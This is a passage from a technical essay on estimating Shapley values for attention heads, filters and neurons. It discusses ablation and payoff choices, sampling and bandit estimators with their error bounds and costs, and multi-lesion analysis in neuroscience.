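Coalitions also raise choices that don't exist when one component is ablated alone. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example with input features that also applies to heads. Two heads both output 1 on half of all inputs and both output 0 on the other half, and the network multiplies their outputs. On the current input both output 1, so the result is 1. If we ablate both heads by resampling from the same random input, the network outputs 0.5 on average. The total to be divided is then 0.5, and each head's share is 0.25. If we resample each head from its own random input, the average output is 0.25, because the heads now sometimes disagree. The total is then 0.75, and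 each head's share is 0.375. Ablating a single head lowers the output by 0.5 on average under either method, so ablating heads one at a time can't show that the choice matters.

When all removed components take their activations from the same replacement input, the Shapley values under resampling are the average of the values computed for each possible replacement input. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves this for input features, and the same result follows for components by additivity. Mean ablation averages the activations first and computes the values once. This gives the same result for linear models, but mean ablation is used on nonlinear networks, where the results can differ.

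An advantage of counterfactual ablation is that the empty and full coalitions can both be ordinary runs of the network. If every component, including the token embeddings, takes its output from the same edited sentence, the fully ablated network is the network run on that sentence. *Circuit Fingerprints* sets up its three-player game this way, taking the absent query, key or value input from the corrupted prompt. The coalitions in between still mix activations from two sentences, and there is no guarantee that later layers process these mixtures sensibly.

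In optimal ablation, the best constant for a head depends on which other components are intact, because the constant has to work with their outputs. Refitting the constants for every coalition would take 1,023 separate optimizations in the ten-head game that Aghilar and colleagues ran, one for each coalition that lacks at least one head. Li and Janson consider refitting intractable even for circuit search, where it rules out two standard algorithms that score candidate circuits or edges one at a time. Refitting also resembles retraining the network for each coalition, which Ghorbani and Zou refused to do. GPT-2 small's heads each output 64 numbers per token, so a coalition without any heads would have at least 9,216 adjustable constants.

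A researcher could fit each constant once, with only that component ablated, and use it in every coalition. The game then takes as little computation as one with mean ablation, but the constants are no longer guaranteed to give the smallest loss once a second component is missing. An intermediate option is to fit a single set of constants on many random coalitions, so that they do reasonably well on average. Li and Janson do something similar in their circuit search, adjusting the constants by gradient descent while sampling which edges to keep. For Shapley values, the researcher would draw each coalition size with equal probability, to match the weighting in the Shapley formula.

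A more radical solution is to train the network to cope with missing parts. Dropout, a common training method, sets random components to zero during training, so the network learns to treat a zero as a missing component. Zero ablation then measures the effect of deletion much more accurately. But Li and Janson point out that dropout encourages a network to spread each function over many components, which makes it harder to interpret, and that retraining produces a different network from the one the researcher set out to study.

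### Evidence from circuits

Researchers who test circuits have been measuring single coalitions for years, and their results show how much the replacement value can matter when most of a network is ablated. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices in any such test: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate whole components, edges or paths, what value to insert, at which token positions, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. No two of the seven well-known studies they compared made the same six choices, and scores for the same circuit varied greatly depending on these choices. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task on which the circuit is judged. For example, mean ablation over sentences about two people preserves whatever the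 sentences have in common, so a circuit can score well without doing any of the general grammatical processing.

The usual faithfulness score shows directly why this carries over to Shapley values. In the version that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses, it is

faithfulness(S) = [v(S) − v(∅)] / [v(N) − v(∅)]

The denominator of faithfulness is the sum of the Shapley values, and it changes with the replacement value because v(∅) does. In the a + c example, the circuit containing only c has a faithfulness of 1/3 under zero ablation and 1 under mean ablation.

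Recent studies of language models have found differences nearly that large. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a way to train a model further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, and evaluates the resulting circuits with counterfactual ablation. Its appendix repeats some tests with mean ablation, on a task where the model completes the documentation of a piece of code. Circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B then scored 0.00, while one in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. In models without the further training, the circuits that still performed well under a different ablation method generally kept most of the network's edges. This pattern is consistent with the replacement value mattering more as more edges are ablated. That would be a problem for Shapley values, which give half their weight to coalitions in which most components are missing.

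Zero ablation can also make the wrong components look sufficient. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, found that scores varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In Llama-3B, when everything else was set to zero, a comparison set of heads preserved accuracy better than the circuit did on several languages, yet ablating that set did much less damage than ablating the circuit. Setting the other heads to zero may have helped by removing heads that interfere. If so, a Shapley game that used zero ablation would credit the comparison set for the effect of removing those heads.

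The methods sometimes agree. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined a model that sees a few sums whose answers are all one too high and continues the pattern. The study replaced the outputs of the heads responsible for the extra 1 with zeros, with means or with values specific to each prompt. In every case the model went back to giving the correct sums 100 per cent of the time. Because the effect was total and was measured by accuracy, moderate differences between the methods would not have shown up.

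Researchers have not settled on one method for removing a component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments but concedes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component, and repeats them with mean ablation as a check. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists the standard complaints about mean ablation, including that its effects on performance can be unpredictable, but uses it because a stricter test was much harder to satisfy and activation patching gave less complete circuits. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures fixed sets of heads under removal and under patching in both directions, and treats the effect as relative to the replacement instead of seeking a single correct score. Computing Shapley values with at least two replacement values would be the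 equivalent precaution, but would at least double the computation.

### The choice of payoff

Even with the replacement value fixed, the shares depend on what the researcher measures at the output. Suppose the correct answer is "Mary", and two heads each add 2 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", which is −1 when both are ablated. The loss in the table is the negative log probability of "Mary", with only the two names as candidates.

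| Heads intact | Logit difference | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | 0 | 1.31 |
| either one | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| both | 3 | 1 | 0.05 |

On the logit difference, the heads contribute independently, so each gets 2 from both Shapley values and one-at-a-time ablation. On accuracy, they form an OR gate, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2 but a one-at-a-time score of 0. The loss falls between these two cases, giving each head a Shapley value of 0.63 and a one-at-a-time score of 0.26. Whether the two heads are redundant therefore depends on the choice of payoff. Users care about accuracy, but it ignores everything that doesn't change the top answer, so a component that only adds to an already sufficient margin looks useless.

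The logit difference is the standard payoff for the Mary-and-John task, but it requires a specific wrong answer to compare with. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, used it alongside the memorized word's logit to find what makes a model start reciting its training data. When they compared a recited continuation with one that had diverged from the training data, the two texts no longer had matching candidate words, so they used only the memorized word's logit and accuracy. The logit difference is also unbounded, and faithfulness scores computed from it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), a circuit for arithmetic scored −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, worse than the fully ablated model.

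García-Carrasco and colleagues prefer the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole predicted distribution has moved from the intact model's and works for any prediction of a single token. Li and Janson use it too. The choice affects how much credit a component gets. Li and Janson imagine a model that computes a nearly ideal answer and then adds noise that changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. A component that adds this noise gets no credit if the payoff is the loss on the correct labels, but it does under the KL divergence, because removing it changes the predictions. Similarly, a component that makes the model worse at the task can have a negative share under the loss and a positive one under the KL divergence. Li and Janson accept this because they want to explain what the model does, including its mistakes. Someone deciding which heads to delete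 would want to use the loss on the correct labels.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) computes a payoff from the entropy of the heads' attention patterns, without using the model's output.

### Many Shapley values for one model

Sundararajan and Najmi mainly argue that the uniqueness theorem can't justify any particular method for explaining a model, because people define the value function in so many ways. They studied input features, where three definitions are common. An absent feature can take its value from a fixed baseline input, from a random input, or from a random input that agrees with the current one on all the features still present. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) calls the resulting scores baseline, interventional and conditional Shapley values, and obtains all three by putting different value functions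 into one formula. For components, zero, mean and fixed optimal ablation correspond to the baseline definition, and resampling corresponds to the interventional one. Gradient methods also need a baseline input.

The conditional version can give credit to features that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model that takes two inputs, x and y, but ignores x and outputs y². Nearly all the data has x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, so the average output is 2.5. For a rare input with x = 5 and y = 5, the output is 25, and the conditional version splits the difference of 22.5 equally between x and y, because either value alone is enough to identify the input. They found the same fault with a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. The model uses three of ten features, but the conditional version gave credit to the other seven.

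This doesn't contradict the null-player axiom, because x changes the payoff in the conditional game and so is not a null player. The axioms hold for the value function, but people mistakenly assume that they also hold for the model. To fix this, Sundararajan and Najmi state the conditions for the model itself and add two more. Changing a feature's units must not affect its score, and if the output never falls as a feature increases, raising that feature's value must not lower its score. Only Baseline Shapley meets all these conditions, but the researcher still has to choose the baseline.

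Defenders of the conditional version reply that the alternatives have the opposite bias. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that baseline and interventional scores greatly overemphasize the model's algebra over the data's statistical structure. For input features this is a real disagreement, since one person may want to understand a loan model and another may want to understand the relation between income and default.

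I think the conditional method clearly doesn't work for components, because it would give every head the same share, whatever the head does. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the method gives every feature the same share when none of the current input's feature values occurs anywhere else in the data. A head's output is a long list of numbers that almost never recurs exactly, so any single intact head would identify the input and let the method fill in all the others.

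Sundararajan and Najmi regard the free choice of baseline as useful. They suggest, for example, explaining a loan refusal with a baseline that has the applicant's own age, so that age gets no credit, because the applicant may want an explanation in terms of things that can change. Similarly, when the baseline for attention heads is a counterfactual sentence that changes only the names, a head that handles only the grammar gets no credit.

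## Estimating the values by sampling, truncation and bandits

Once the researcher has chosen a replacement value and a way to measure payoff, she has to run the network to find each coalition's payoff. An exact calculation needs all of these payoffs, because each one enters every component's Shapley value, with a plus sign for components in the coalition and a minus sign for the others. With n components, this takes 2<sup>n</sup> evaluations, each measuring the network's performance on a set of test inputs with one coalition intact. At a tenth of a second per evaluation, 20 components take 29 hours and 30 components take more than three years.

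Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, tried to calculate exact Shapley values on a small dataset and had finished 30 per cent of the calculation after a week on four GPUs. They can't have attempted this for all of the roughly 4,000 filters in ResNet-18, the image network in their main experiments, because no computer could evaluate 30 per cent of 2<sup>4,000</sup> coalitions.

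### One ordering at a time

The Shapley value is an average over orderings of the players, so it can be estimated from a random sample of them. Mann and Shapley did this in 1960 for voting power in the US electoral college. Castro, Gómez and Tejada extended the idea to cooperative games in general in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009).

The researcher ablates every component and measures the payoff, then restores the components one at a time in random order, measuring the payoff after each step. The change in payoff at each step is the restored component's marginal contribution. The payoff after one step is also the payoff before the next, so an ordering of n components takes n + 1 evaluations, compared with nearly twice as many if each contribution were measured separately. She repeats this with new random orders and averages each component's contributions.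 As Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) note in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, the estimate is right on average, and its typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orderings, so halving the error takes four times as many.

The estimated shares add up to the right total even after a single ordering, so researchers can't use the total to check how accurate the individual shares are.

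### How many orderings are enough

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, answer this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to stray from the true average. Let r be the range of a component's marginal contributions, meaning the largest minus the smallest. To keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the researcher needs m orderings, where

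m ≥ ln(2/δ) × r² / (2ε²)

Suppose a researcher wants an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, so ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. If the payoff is accuracy, restoring a component could change it by anything from −1 to 1, so the range r is 2. The formula gives 3.69 × 4 / 0.0002, or about 74,000 orderings. With 144 attention heads, each ordering takes 145 evaluations, for a total of 10.7 million. At a tenth of a second each, they would take 12 days.

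The 95 per cent confidence level applies to each head separately. To be 95 per cent confident that all 144 estimates are within 0.01 of their true values, she can divide δ by 144, which raises the number of orderings to about 173,000.

Even then, the estimates would be too coarse for most heads. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, studied XLM-R Base, a multilingual language model with 144 heads. They trained it to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it was right on 84.1 per cent of English pairs. If the model without any heads guesses among the three answers, the heads together account for about 51 percentage points of accuracy, or 0.35 points each on average. An error of one point is nearly three times that average. Reducing the error to a tenth of a point would take 100 times as many orderings.

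Hoeffding's inequality gives a worst-case bound for a given range, so a smaller range greatly reduces the number of orderings needed. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) applies the formula with each player's own range. A head that never moves accuracy by more than five points in either direction has a range of 0.1 and needs only 185 orderings. But the researcher must know this range in advance, and a head's largest effect may occur in coalitions that she rarely samples.

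A researcher can use the spread of a head's contributions to decide how many orderings to sample. If the contributions have a standard deviation of 0.05, Chebyshev's inequality gives 500 orderings for an estimate within 0.01 of the true value with 95% probability. Castro, Gómez and Tejada treat the sample average as normally distributed, which reduces the number to 96. Maleki and colleagues object that this approximation is exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity, and that its error for a finite sample is unknown.

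Sampling can miss a component that matters only occasionally. Suppose a component adds 1 to the payoff in 2 per cent of orderings and nothing in the rest, so its value is 0.02. A sample of 50 orderings has a 36 per cent chance of containing none of the orderings where it matters. The researcher would then estimate both the value and the standard deviation as zero and conclude that the component is certainly useless.

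### Truncated Multi-Armed Bandit Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou mainly wanted to find which of the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3 had the largest Shapley values. Their algorithm takes as inputs the payoff function, the number k of top components to find (they used 100), a tolerance ε (they used 0.0001), a failure probability δ, and a payoff v<sub>T</sub> below which they consider the network to have stopped working.

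1. Put every component on an active list, and set its average contribution and variance to zero.
2. Draw a random order and measure the payoff of the intact network.
3. Ablate the components one after another in that order. For each component on the active list, record the drop in the payoff as one sample of its marginal contribution.
4. Once the payoff falls below v<sub>T</sub>, stop running the network and record a drop of zero for the active components still to come.
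5. Update the average, variance and confidence interval of each component sampled.
6. Keep a component on the active list only if its interval, shortened by ε at each end, still contains the k-th largest average.
7. Go back to step 2 with a new order, and stop when the list is empty.

A random order read backwards is also a random order, so ablating components gives the same Shapley values as restoring them. The direction matters for step 4, because ablating from the intact network makes it possible to skip the rest of the order once the network stops working, whereas restoring from the empty coalition requires repeated tests to find out when the network starts working.

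Step 6 treats sampling as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player tries to find the best slot machines in a row with few plays, without knowing their payouts. Each component is a machine and each marginal contribution is a play. If a filter's interval lies entirely below the k-th largest average, the filter is very unlikely to belong in the top k, so there is no need to keep sampling it. Sampling can also stop if the interval lies entirely above that average, because the filter is then very likely to belong in the top k.

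The intervals come from the empirical Bernstein bound. After t samples of a component with measured variance V, its average is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no further from the true value than

√(2V ln(2/δ) / t) + 7R ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1))

where R is the range of its contributions. The first term shrinks when the measured contributions vary little. The second allows for the chance that the sample has missed a rare large contribution. For the component that showed 50 zeros, with R equal to 1 and δ to 0.05, it gives an interval of ±0.18, which is wide enough to include the true value of 0.02.

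Ghorbani and Zou set R to 1 because removing a filter can't change accuracy by more than 100 percentage points. But removal can raise or lower accuracy, so the full range is 2, and their intervals are narrower than the theorem allows. This probably matters little, because removing a single filter rarely changes accuracy by close to that much.

### The SqueezeNet test and the Inception-v3 run

Ghorbani and Zou compared plain sampling with their bandit algorithm on the 2,976 filters of SqueezeNet, the network that classifies faces by gender. Plain sampling needed about 100,000 samples per filter. The bandit algorithm needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters, and on average 8.7 per cent as many as plain sampling. A small group of filters with values close to the k-th largest still needed a great many samples. The values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988 and an R² of 0.975.

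The size of the saving depends partly on how cautious the stopping rule is. With δ at 0.05, the second term of the bound would stay above 0.0001 until a filter had about 86,000 samples, even if its contributions never varied. Most of the 100,000 samples in plain sampling therefore go towards ruling out rare large contributions that have not appeared in the data. Ghorbani and Zou conclude from the close agreement that the bounds are pessimistic. Stopping plain sampling much earlier might have given nearly the same ranking.

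Taking fewer samples also doesn't reduce the number of evaluations proportionally. When all components are active, each evaluation is used for two contributions, after one component's removal and before the next. When few are active, each sample usually needs two evaluations of its own, one before the component is removed and one after. Ghorbani and Zou report about 11 times fewer runs of the network, but the actual reduction could be little more than half that.

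Truncation saves more evaluations. Inception-v3 fails after losing about 10 per cent of its filters, so truncation skips more than 90 per cent of each ordering. SqueezeNet fails after losing about a fifth, so truncation would cut its evaluations about fivefold.

With both savings, the run on Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. To shorten each evaluation, Ghorbani and Zou drew a new batch of 128 images for each ordering instead of using all 25,000. This adds noise but doesn't bias the average, because Shapley values are additive and can be averaged over images as well as orderings. They report using 3,000 orderings and removing fewer than 1,500 filters in most of them. That makes at most about 4.5 million evaluations, although they give the total as 45 million.

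The number of orderings is also hard to reconcile with the stopping rule. The k-th largest average belongs to the filter in k-th place, so it always lies inside that filter's own interval, and the filter can leave the active list only when the interval has shrunk to ±ε. With the settings listed for Inception-v3, this takes about 70,000 samples. The run must have used a looser stopping criterion or different settings. The very top filters are probably still correct, but the ranking around 100th place is less certain than the algorithm is meant to guarantee.

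### How truncation biases the estimate

Ghorbani and Zou's truncation does little harm if the network has already stopped working when its accuracy falls below the threshold, because the contributions it skips are then close to zero. The choice of threshold still matters, and the paper's appendices give two different values for Inception-v3, 20 per cent accuracy and 10 per cent. Since the fully ablated network scores about 0.1 per cent, a cut-off at 20 per cent could leave almost 20 of the 74 points of accuracy unassigned. With truncation, additivity also no longer holds exactly, because each payoff has its own cut-off point.

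Held and Yang adapted the algorithm to attention heads, which they ablated by setting their outputs to zero. To avoid choosing a truncation threshold for every dataset, they stopped each ordering once fewer than half of the heads remained. This halves the computation but biases the values, because the network may still work at that point and the effects of removing the remaining heads go unmeasured. They introduced this bias deliberately, so that the values would describe heads in a mostly intact network.

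As an example of the bias, suppose that two of the 144 heads can do the same job, and the payoff is 1 as long as either is intact. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2, because each is equally likely to be the last one removed. If the researcher stops each ordering halfway and averages only the contributions she measured, each head's estimate falls to about 1/4, because its measured contribution is 1 only if its partner was removed earlier. If the payoff instead requires both heads, their Shapley values are still 1/2, but the estimates rise to about 3/4. The truncated average therefore gives three times as much credit to heads that only work together as to heads that can replace each other.

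Stopping each ordering after the first removal gives exactly the leave-one-out scores, so truncation by number of components moves the estimate part of the way from the Shapley value to leave-one-out. Held and Yang's rule estimates a well-defined average over coalitions that contain at least half of the other heads, with every size equally likely. This average satisfies the null-player, symmetry and additivity axioms but, like the Banzhaf value, not efficiency. Someone who distrusts measurements on networks with a hundred missing heads may well prefer it, but anyone who calls it a Shapley value should say where the truncation stops.

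A fragile network produces nearly the same pattern without truncation, so truncation doesn't explain everything. In a network that stops working after losing a tenth of its filters, a filter with no substitute gets credit whenever it falls in the first tenth of an ordering. A filter with one perfect substitute gets credit only if both fall there and the substitute is removed first, which happens in about 0.5 per cent of orderings. The exact Shapley value of a filter with a substitute is therefore about a twentieth of that of a filter without one.

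Held and Yang also changed when sampling stops. They were looking for heads that harm performance in a particular language, so they stop sampling a head once the lower end of its confidence interval is above zero, when it is unlikely to be harmful. Their version of the Bernstein bound has slightly different constants, and with their δ of 0.1, even a head that always adds 0.01 needs about 1,000 samples to pass this test. Useless or harmful heads never pass, so the run needs another limit. They also set R to 1, arguing that the model's worst possible performance is zero. That limits the payoff to between 0 and 1, but changes in the payoff can still range from −1 to 1.

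Accuracy was measured on 512 examples per language, so one example accounts for 0.2 percentage points. All the computation ran on a single graphics card with 12 GB of memory. Three separate runs identified the same set of harmful heads.

### Choosing the orders more carefully

Sampling random removal orders leaves coalition sizes to chance, which adds avoidable variation to the estimate. Stratified sampling groups a component's marginal contributions by the size of the coalition it joins, samples each group separately and averages the results. Suppose a head adds 0.1 when at least nine-tenths of the network is intact, and nothing otherwise. Under plain sampling, the estimate depends on how often the head comes near the start of the removal order. With one sample from each group, the estimate is exact.

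*Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* proves that stratified sampling never has a higher variance than plain sampling when the samples are allocated optimally among the groups. Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues (2017) found gains of about 30 per cent on average and more than 80 per cent in the best case in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*. However, stratified sampling can require many samples because every component has one group for each coalition size. Mitchell and colleagues give a minimum of 2n² samples for n components, which is about 41,000 for 144 heads and 593 million for the filters of Inception-v3.

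Antithetic sampling, which uses each random order and then its reverse, is much simpler. A component that comes early in one order comes late in the other, so its two contributions tend to err in opposite directions. If components interact only in pairs, the average of a component's two contributions is exactly its Shapley value, because each other component comes before it in one of the two orders. In the maximum network, restoring A, B and C in that order reduces the error by 10.42, 10.42 and 29.17. The reverse order gives 2.08 for A, 2.08 for B and 45.83 for C. The averages, 6.25, 6.25 and 37.5, are the exact values. Interactions among three or more components break this equality, so one order and its reverse aren't enough for the game in which C needs A or B.

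Mitchell and colleagues compared five existing samplers on decision-tree models of six tabular datasets, where a special algorithm can compute the exact values. Antithetic sampling had the lowest error on all six. Their extension of it, which draws larger sets of orders that are as different from one another as possible, did about as well with few samples and better with many. The players were all input features, and each game had between 8 and 107 of them.

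The gain from using reversed orders would be much smaller in a fragile network. A filter in the first tenth of one order is in the last tenth of its reverse, where it contributes nothing in Inception-v3. If a filter's contribution is constant in the first tenth of an order and zero elsewhere, using reversed orders reduces the variance by only about 11 per cent.

### Fitting a regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates all the values at once by regression. The researcher draws coalitions, measures their payoffs and looks for one number per component such that adding up the numbers of the intact components predicts each payoff as closely as possible. For a coalition S, the squared error counts with the weight

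(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. This weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit has to match those two payoffs exactly, which makes the shares add up to the right total. With all coalitions in the regression, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values.

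This is easy to check in the three-component game. All six remaining coalitions have weight 1/3. A and B are interchangeable, so they get the same value a, and C gets 1 − 2a. The squared errors add up to 12a² − 4a + 1, which is smallest when a is 1/6. This gives the familiar values of 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, compared the usual version of KernelSHAP, which fits the regression to sampled coalitions, with a provably unbiased version. On a model of census incomes, the usual version had almost no bias and much less variance, so they recommend it. They pair each sampled coalition with its complement, the set of components it leaves out, which speeds up convergence much as reversing an order does. Their method also gives uncertainty estimates, which the original lacked.

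Their experiments concern input features, but the regression doesn't depend on that, and they mention individual neurons as possible players. To apply it to heads, a researcher only has to supply the payoff of the ablated network instead of using the default settings, which replace missing input features with values from a reference dataset. She also needs at least about as many coalitions as components, which is easy for 144 heads and harder for 17,216 filters. With that many filters, about 39 per cent of the sampled coalitions would be missing at most a tenth of them. Nearly all the rest would produce networks that no longer work, and would give the regression no information beyond that.

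### Using each evaluation for every component

Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, point out that running the network takes the most compute, so methods should be compared by the number of evaluations they use, not the number of marginal contributions. Their estimator, SVARM, estimates each Shapley value as the average payoff of coalitions that include the component minus the average payoff of coalitions that don't.

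SVARM separately estimates the average value of coalitions with and without each component, so evaluating one coalition can update the estimates for many components. It alternates between two ways of drawing coalitions. A coalition of the first kind updates the "with" average of every component in it, and one of the second kind updates the "without" average of every component it lacks. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that only one pair of distributions over coalition sizes gives the right weights. A refined version groups coalitions by size and updates all components with every evaluation.

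With n players and T evaluations, the variance of SVARM's estimates is at most a multiple of log n / (T − n), compared with n / T for permutation sampling. These bounds leave out a constant that depends on the game, so SVARM isn't always more precise, even for big networks. Its noise comes from the spread of the coalitions' payoffs, while that of permutation sampling comes from the spread of marginal contributions, which is often much smaller. For example, suppose a network has 144 heads and the payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.3. If a head's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 0.03, the basic version of SVARM needs about 15 times as many evaluations as permutation sampling for the same precision. If their standard deviation is 0.2, it needs about a third as many. Reusing evaluations therefore suits games with a few influential players better than games with thousands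 of minor ones.

Neuroscientists often can't choose which parts of a brain to damage, so they have to estimate Shapley values from a fixed set of lesions. In some work on pruning layers, a small surrogate network predicts the payoffs of untested coalitions.

### The recipe in 2026

Vahedifar and colleagues still used the 2020 recipe of sampling, truncation and a bandit rule to choose which filters of ResNet-18 to freeze after it learns each of a series of tasks. None of their three changes to the recipe looks like an improvement. They compute intervals from the normal approximation, which is open to Maleki and colleagues' objection. They also omit the tolerance ε, so the filter in k-th place stays on the active list as long as its contributions vary at all, and the loop as printed would never finish. Finally, they build each coalition up from the empty one instead of ablating components from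 the intact network, and they check the payoff at every step, which takes about as many evaluations as truncation is supposed to save.

The whole method was still feasible to run, taking 47 hours on one graphics card to learn ten tasks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The closest competing method that stores no old data took 38 hours. But Vahedifar and colleagues name the estimation step as the method's main practical limitation and expect it to become a bottleneck for very large models. They hope to update the values during training instead, as other researchers have begun to do for the values of training examples.

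### Which networks are within reach

The number of components matters more than the size of the network, although a larger network makes every evaluation slower.

| Components | Number | Evaluations for exact values | Evaluations for one full ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chosen heads of GPT-2 small | 10 | 1,024 | 11 |
| Layers of GPT-2 small | 12 | 4,096 | 13 |
| Heads of GPT-2 small or XLM-R Base | 144 | 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> | 145 |
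| Filters of SqueezeNet | 2,976 | about 10<sup>896</sup> | 2,977 |
| Filters of Inception-v3 | 17,216 | about 10<sup>5,182</sup> | 17,217 |
| Feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 10<sup>11,097</sup> | 36,865 |

Exact values are practical for up to about 20 components. One graphics card can handle a few hundred heads if the goal is only to find the most important ones. A thousand full orderings of 144 heads take 145,000 evaluations, or four hours at a tenth of a second each. With R = 1, the Bernstein interval is then at least ±0.9 percentage points, so the heads with large values can be identified but the order of the others remains unknown.

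Estimating Shapley values for thousands of filters takes a cluster, unless the network's performance collapses early enough in each ordering for truncation to skip most of the work. A thousand orderings of the feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 small, a very small language model by current standards, would take 43 days at the same speed. Even after a long run, the estimates would be mostly noise, because the average share falls as the number of components rises. If 36,864 neurons divide 100 points of accuracy, the average share is 0.003 points, and measuring differences of that size takes far more orderings than finding a head worth several points.

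For larger models, researchers can treat whole layers or groups of neurons as single components, or use a faster method to pick a few dozen candidates and compute values only for those. Either choice defines a new game. A group's value in the new game generally differs from the sum of its members' values in the original one. Selecting candidates by testing components one at a time tends to miss backup components, which matter only when others are removed.

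## Multi-lesion analysis in brains and artificial networks

Neuroscientists were using the Shapley value on networks in 2004, sixteen years before *Neuron Shapley*, because interactions between parts had complicated their own experiments. They have long studied what a brain region does by observing animals or patients who have lost it. They call this damage a lesion, and it corresponds to ablation in an artificial network. If a lesion impairs speech, the region presumably serves speech. A stricter design, the double dissociation, looks for two lesions with opposite effects, such as one that impairs speech but not vision and another that does the reverse. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) object in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* that this design still damages one region at a time, so it can't show what either region does when the other is missing.

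In the Sprague effect, named after Sprague's 1966 study, one lesion disrupts a behaviour and a second lesion elsewhere partly or fully restores it. Researchers can produce a similar reversal in cats by temporarily cooling patches of cortex until they stop working. According to *Application of Parallel Factor Analysis (PARAFAC) to electrophysiological data*, cooling a region of the parietal cortex in one hemisphere makes a cat neglect half of its visual field, but the neglect disappears when the same region in the other hemisphere is cooled too. A researcher who cooled only one side would wrongly conclude that the cat needs that region to attend to that half of the field.

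### Contribution values that predict lesions

An early response was to look for scores that predict what happens after several lesions at once. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, called their version functional contribution analysis. It gives each part of a network a contribution value, and it chooses the values that best predict the network's performance after multiple lesions. An earlier algorithm of the same kind, which Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin described in *Who Does What?*, shows how such values can be found. It predicts performance as

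f(c<sub>1</sub>m<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>m<sub>2</sub> + … + c<sub>N</sub>m<sub>N</sub>)

where m<sub>i</sub> is 1 if neuron i is intact and 0 if it is lesioned, and c<sub>i</sub> is its contribution value. The sizes of the contribution values add up to 1. The function f can have any smooth shape as long as it never falls when the sum rises, so it can represent a network that tolerates a few lesions and then fails suddenly. The algorithm starts with random contribution values and fits f to the measured lesions. It then holds f fixed, adjusts the values to reduce the squared error, and repeats both steps until the error stops falling.

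Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin tested their algorithm on a ten-neuron network built to mislead simpler methods. Lesioning one neuron at a time missed three neurons that could stand in for one another. Correlating each neuron's activity with performance gave a high score to a neuron that had no influence on the result. Their algorithm identified the role of every neuron from 64 of the 1,024 possible lesion patterns. On 230 test patterns, its predictions had a correlation of 0.9978 with the measured performance.

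They also tested it on the networks of simulated agents that had evolved to forage and navigate. Other analyses had already shown that each network contained a "command neuron" that switched the agent between modes of behaviour, and the algorithm gave this neuron a high value in all three networks they tested. It gave the motor neurons values near zero in an agent with a position sensor, and much higher values in two agents that used feedback from those neurons as a form of memory. In the 2003 paper, contribution values predicted the effects of multiple lesions in evolved agents significantly better than single lesions did.

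However, different contribution values can give equally good predictions. In the three-component game, where the network needs C and at least one of A and B, the values 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for A, B and C predict every coalition perfectly if f jumps from 0 to 1 between 0.6 and 0.7. So do 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with the same f. Both sets rank C first, but C's share is 40 per cent in one and 60 per cent in the other, and the second set gives A and B different shares although they are interchangeable. The set the algorithm finds may depend on its random starting values.

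### Multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis

The Shapley value removes this ambiguity. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA), which treats the parts of a nervous system as players and its performance as the payoff. The paper tried MSA on a computer model of a biological circuit and on data from reversible deactivation. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2006) applied it to the networks that control evolved agents.

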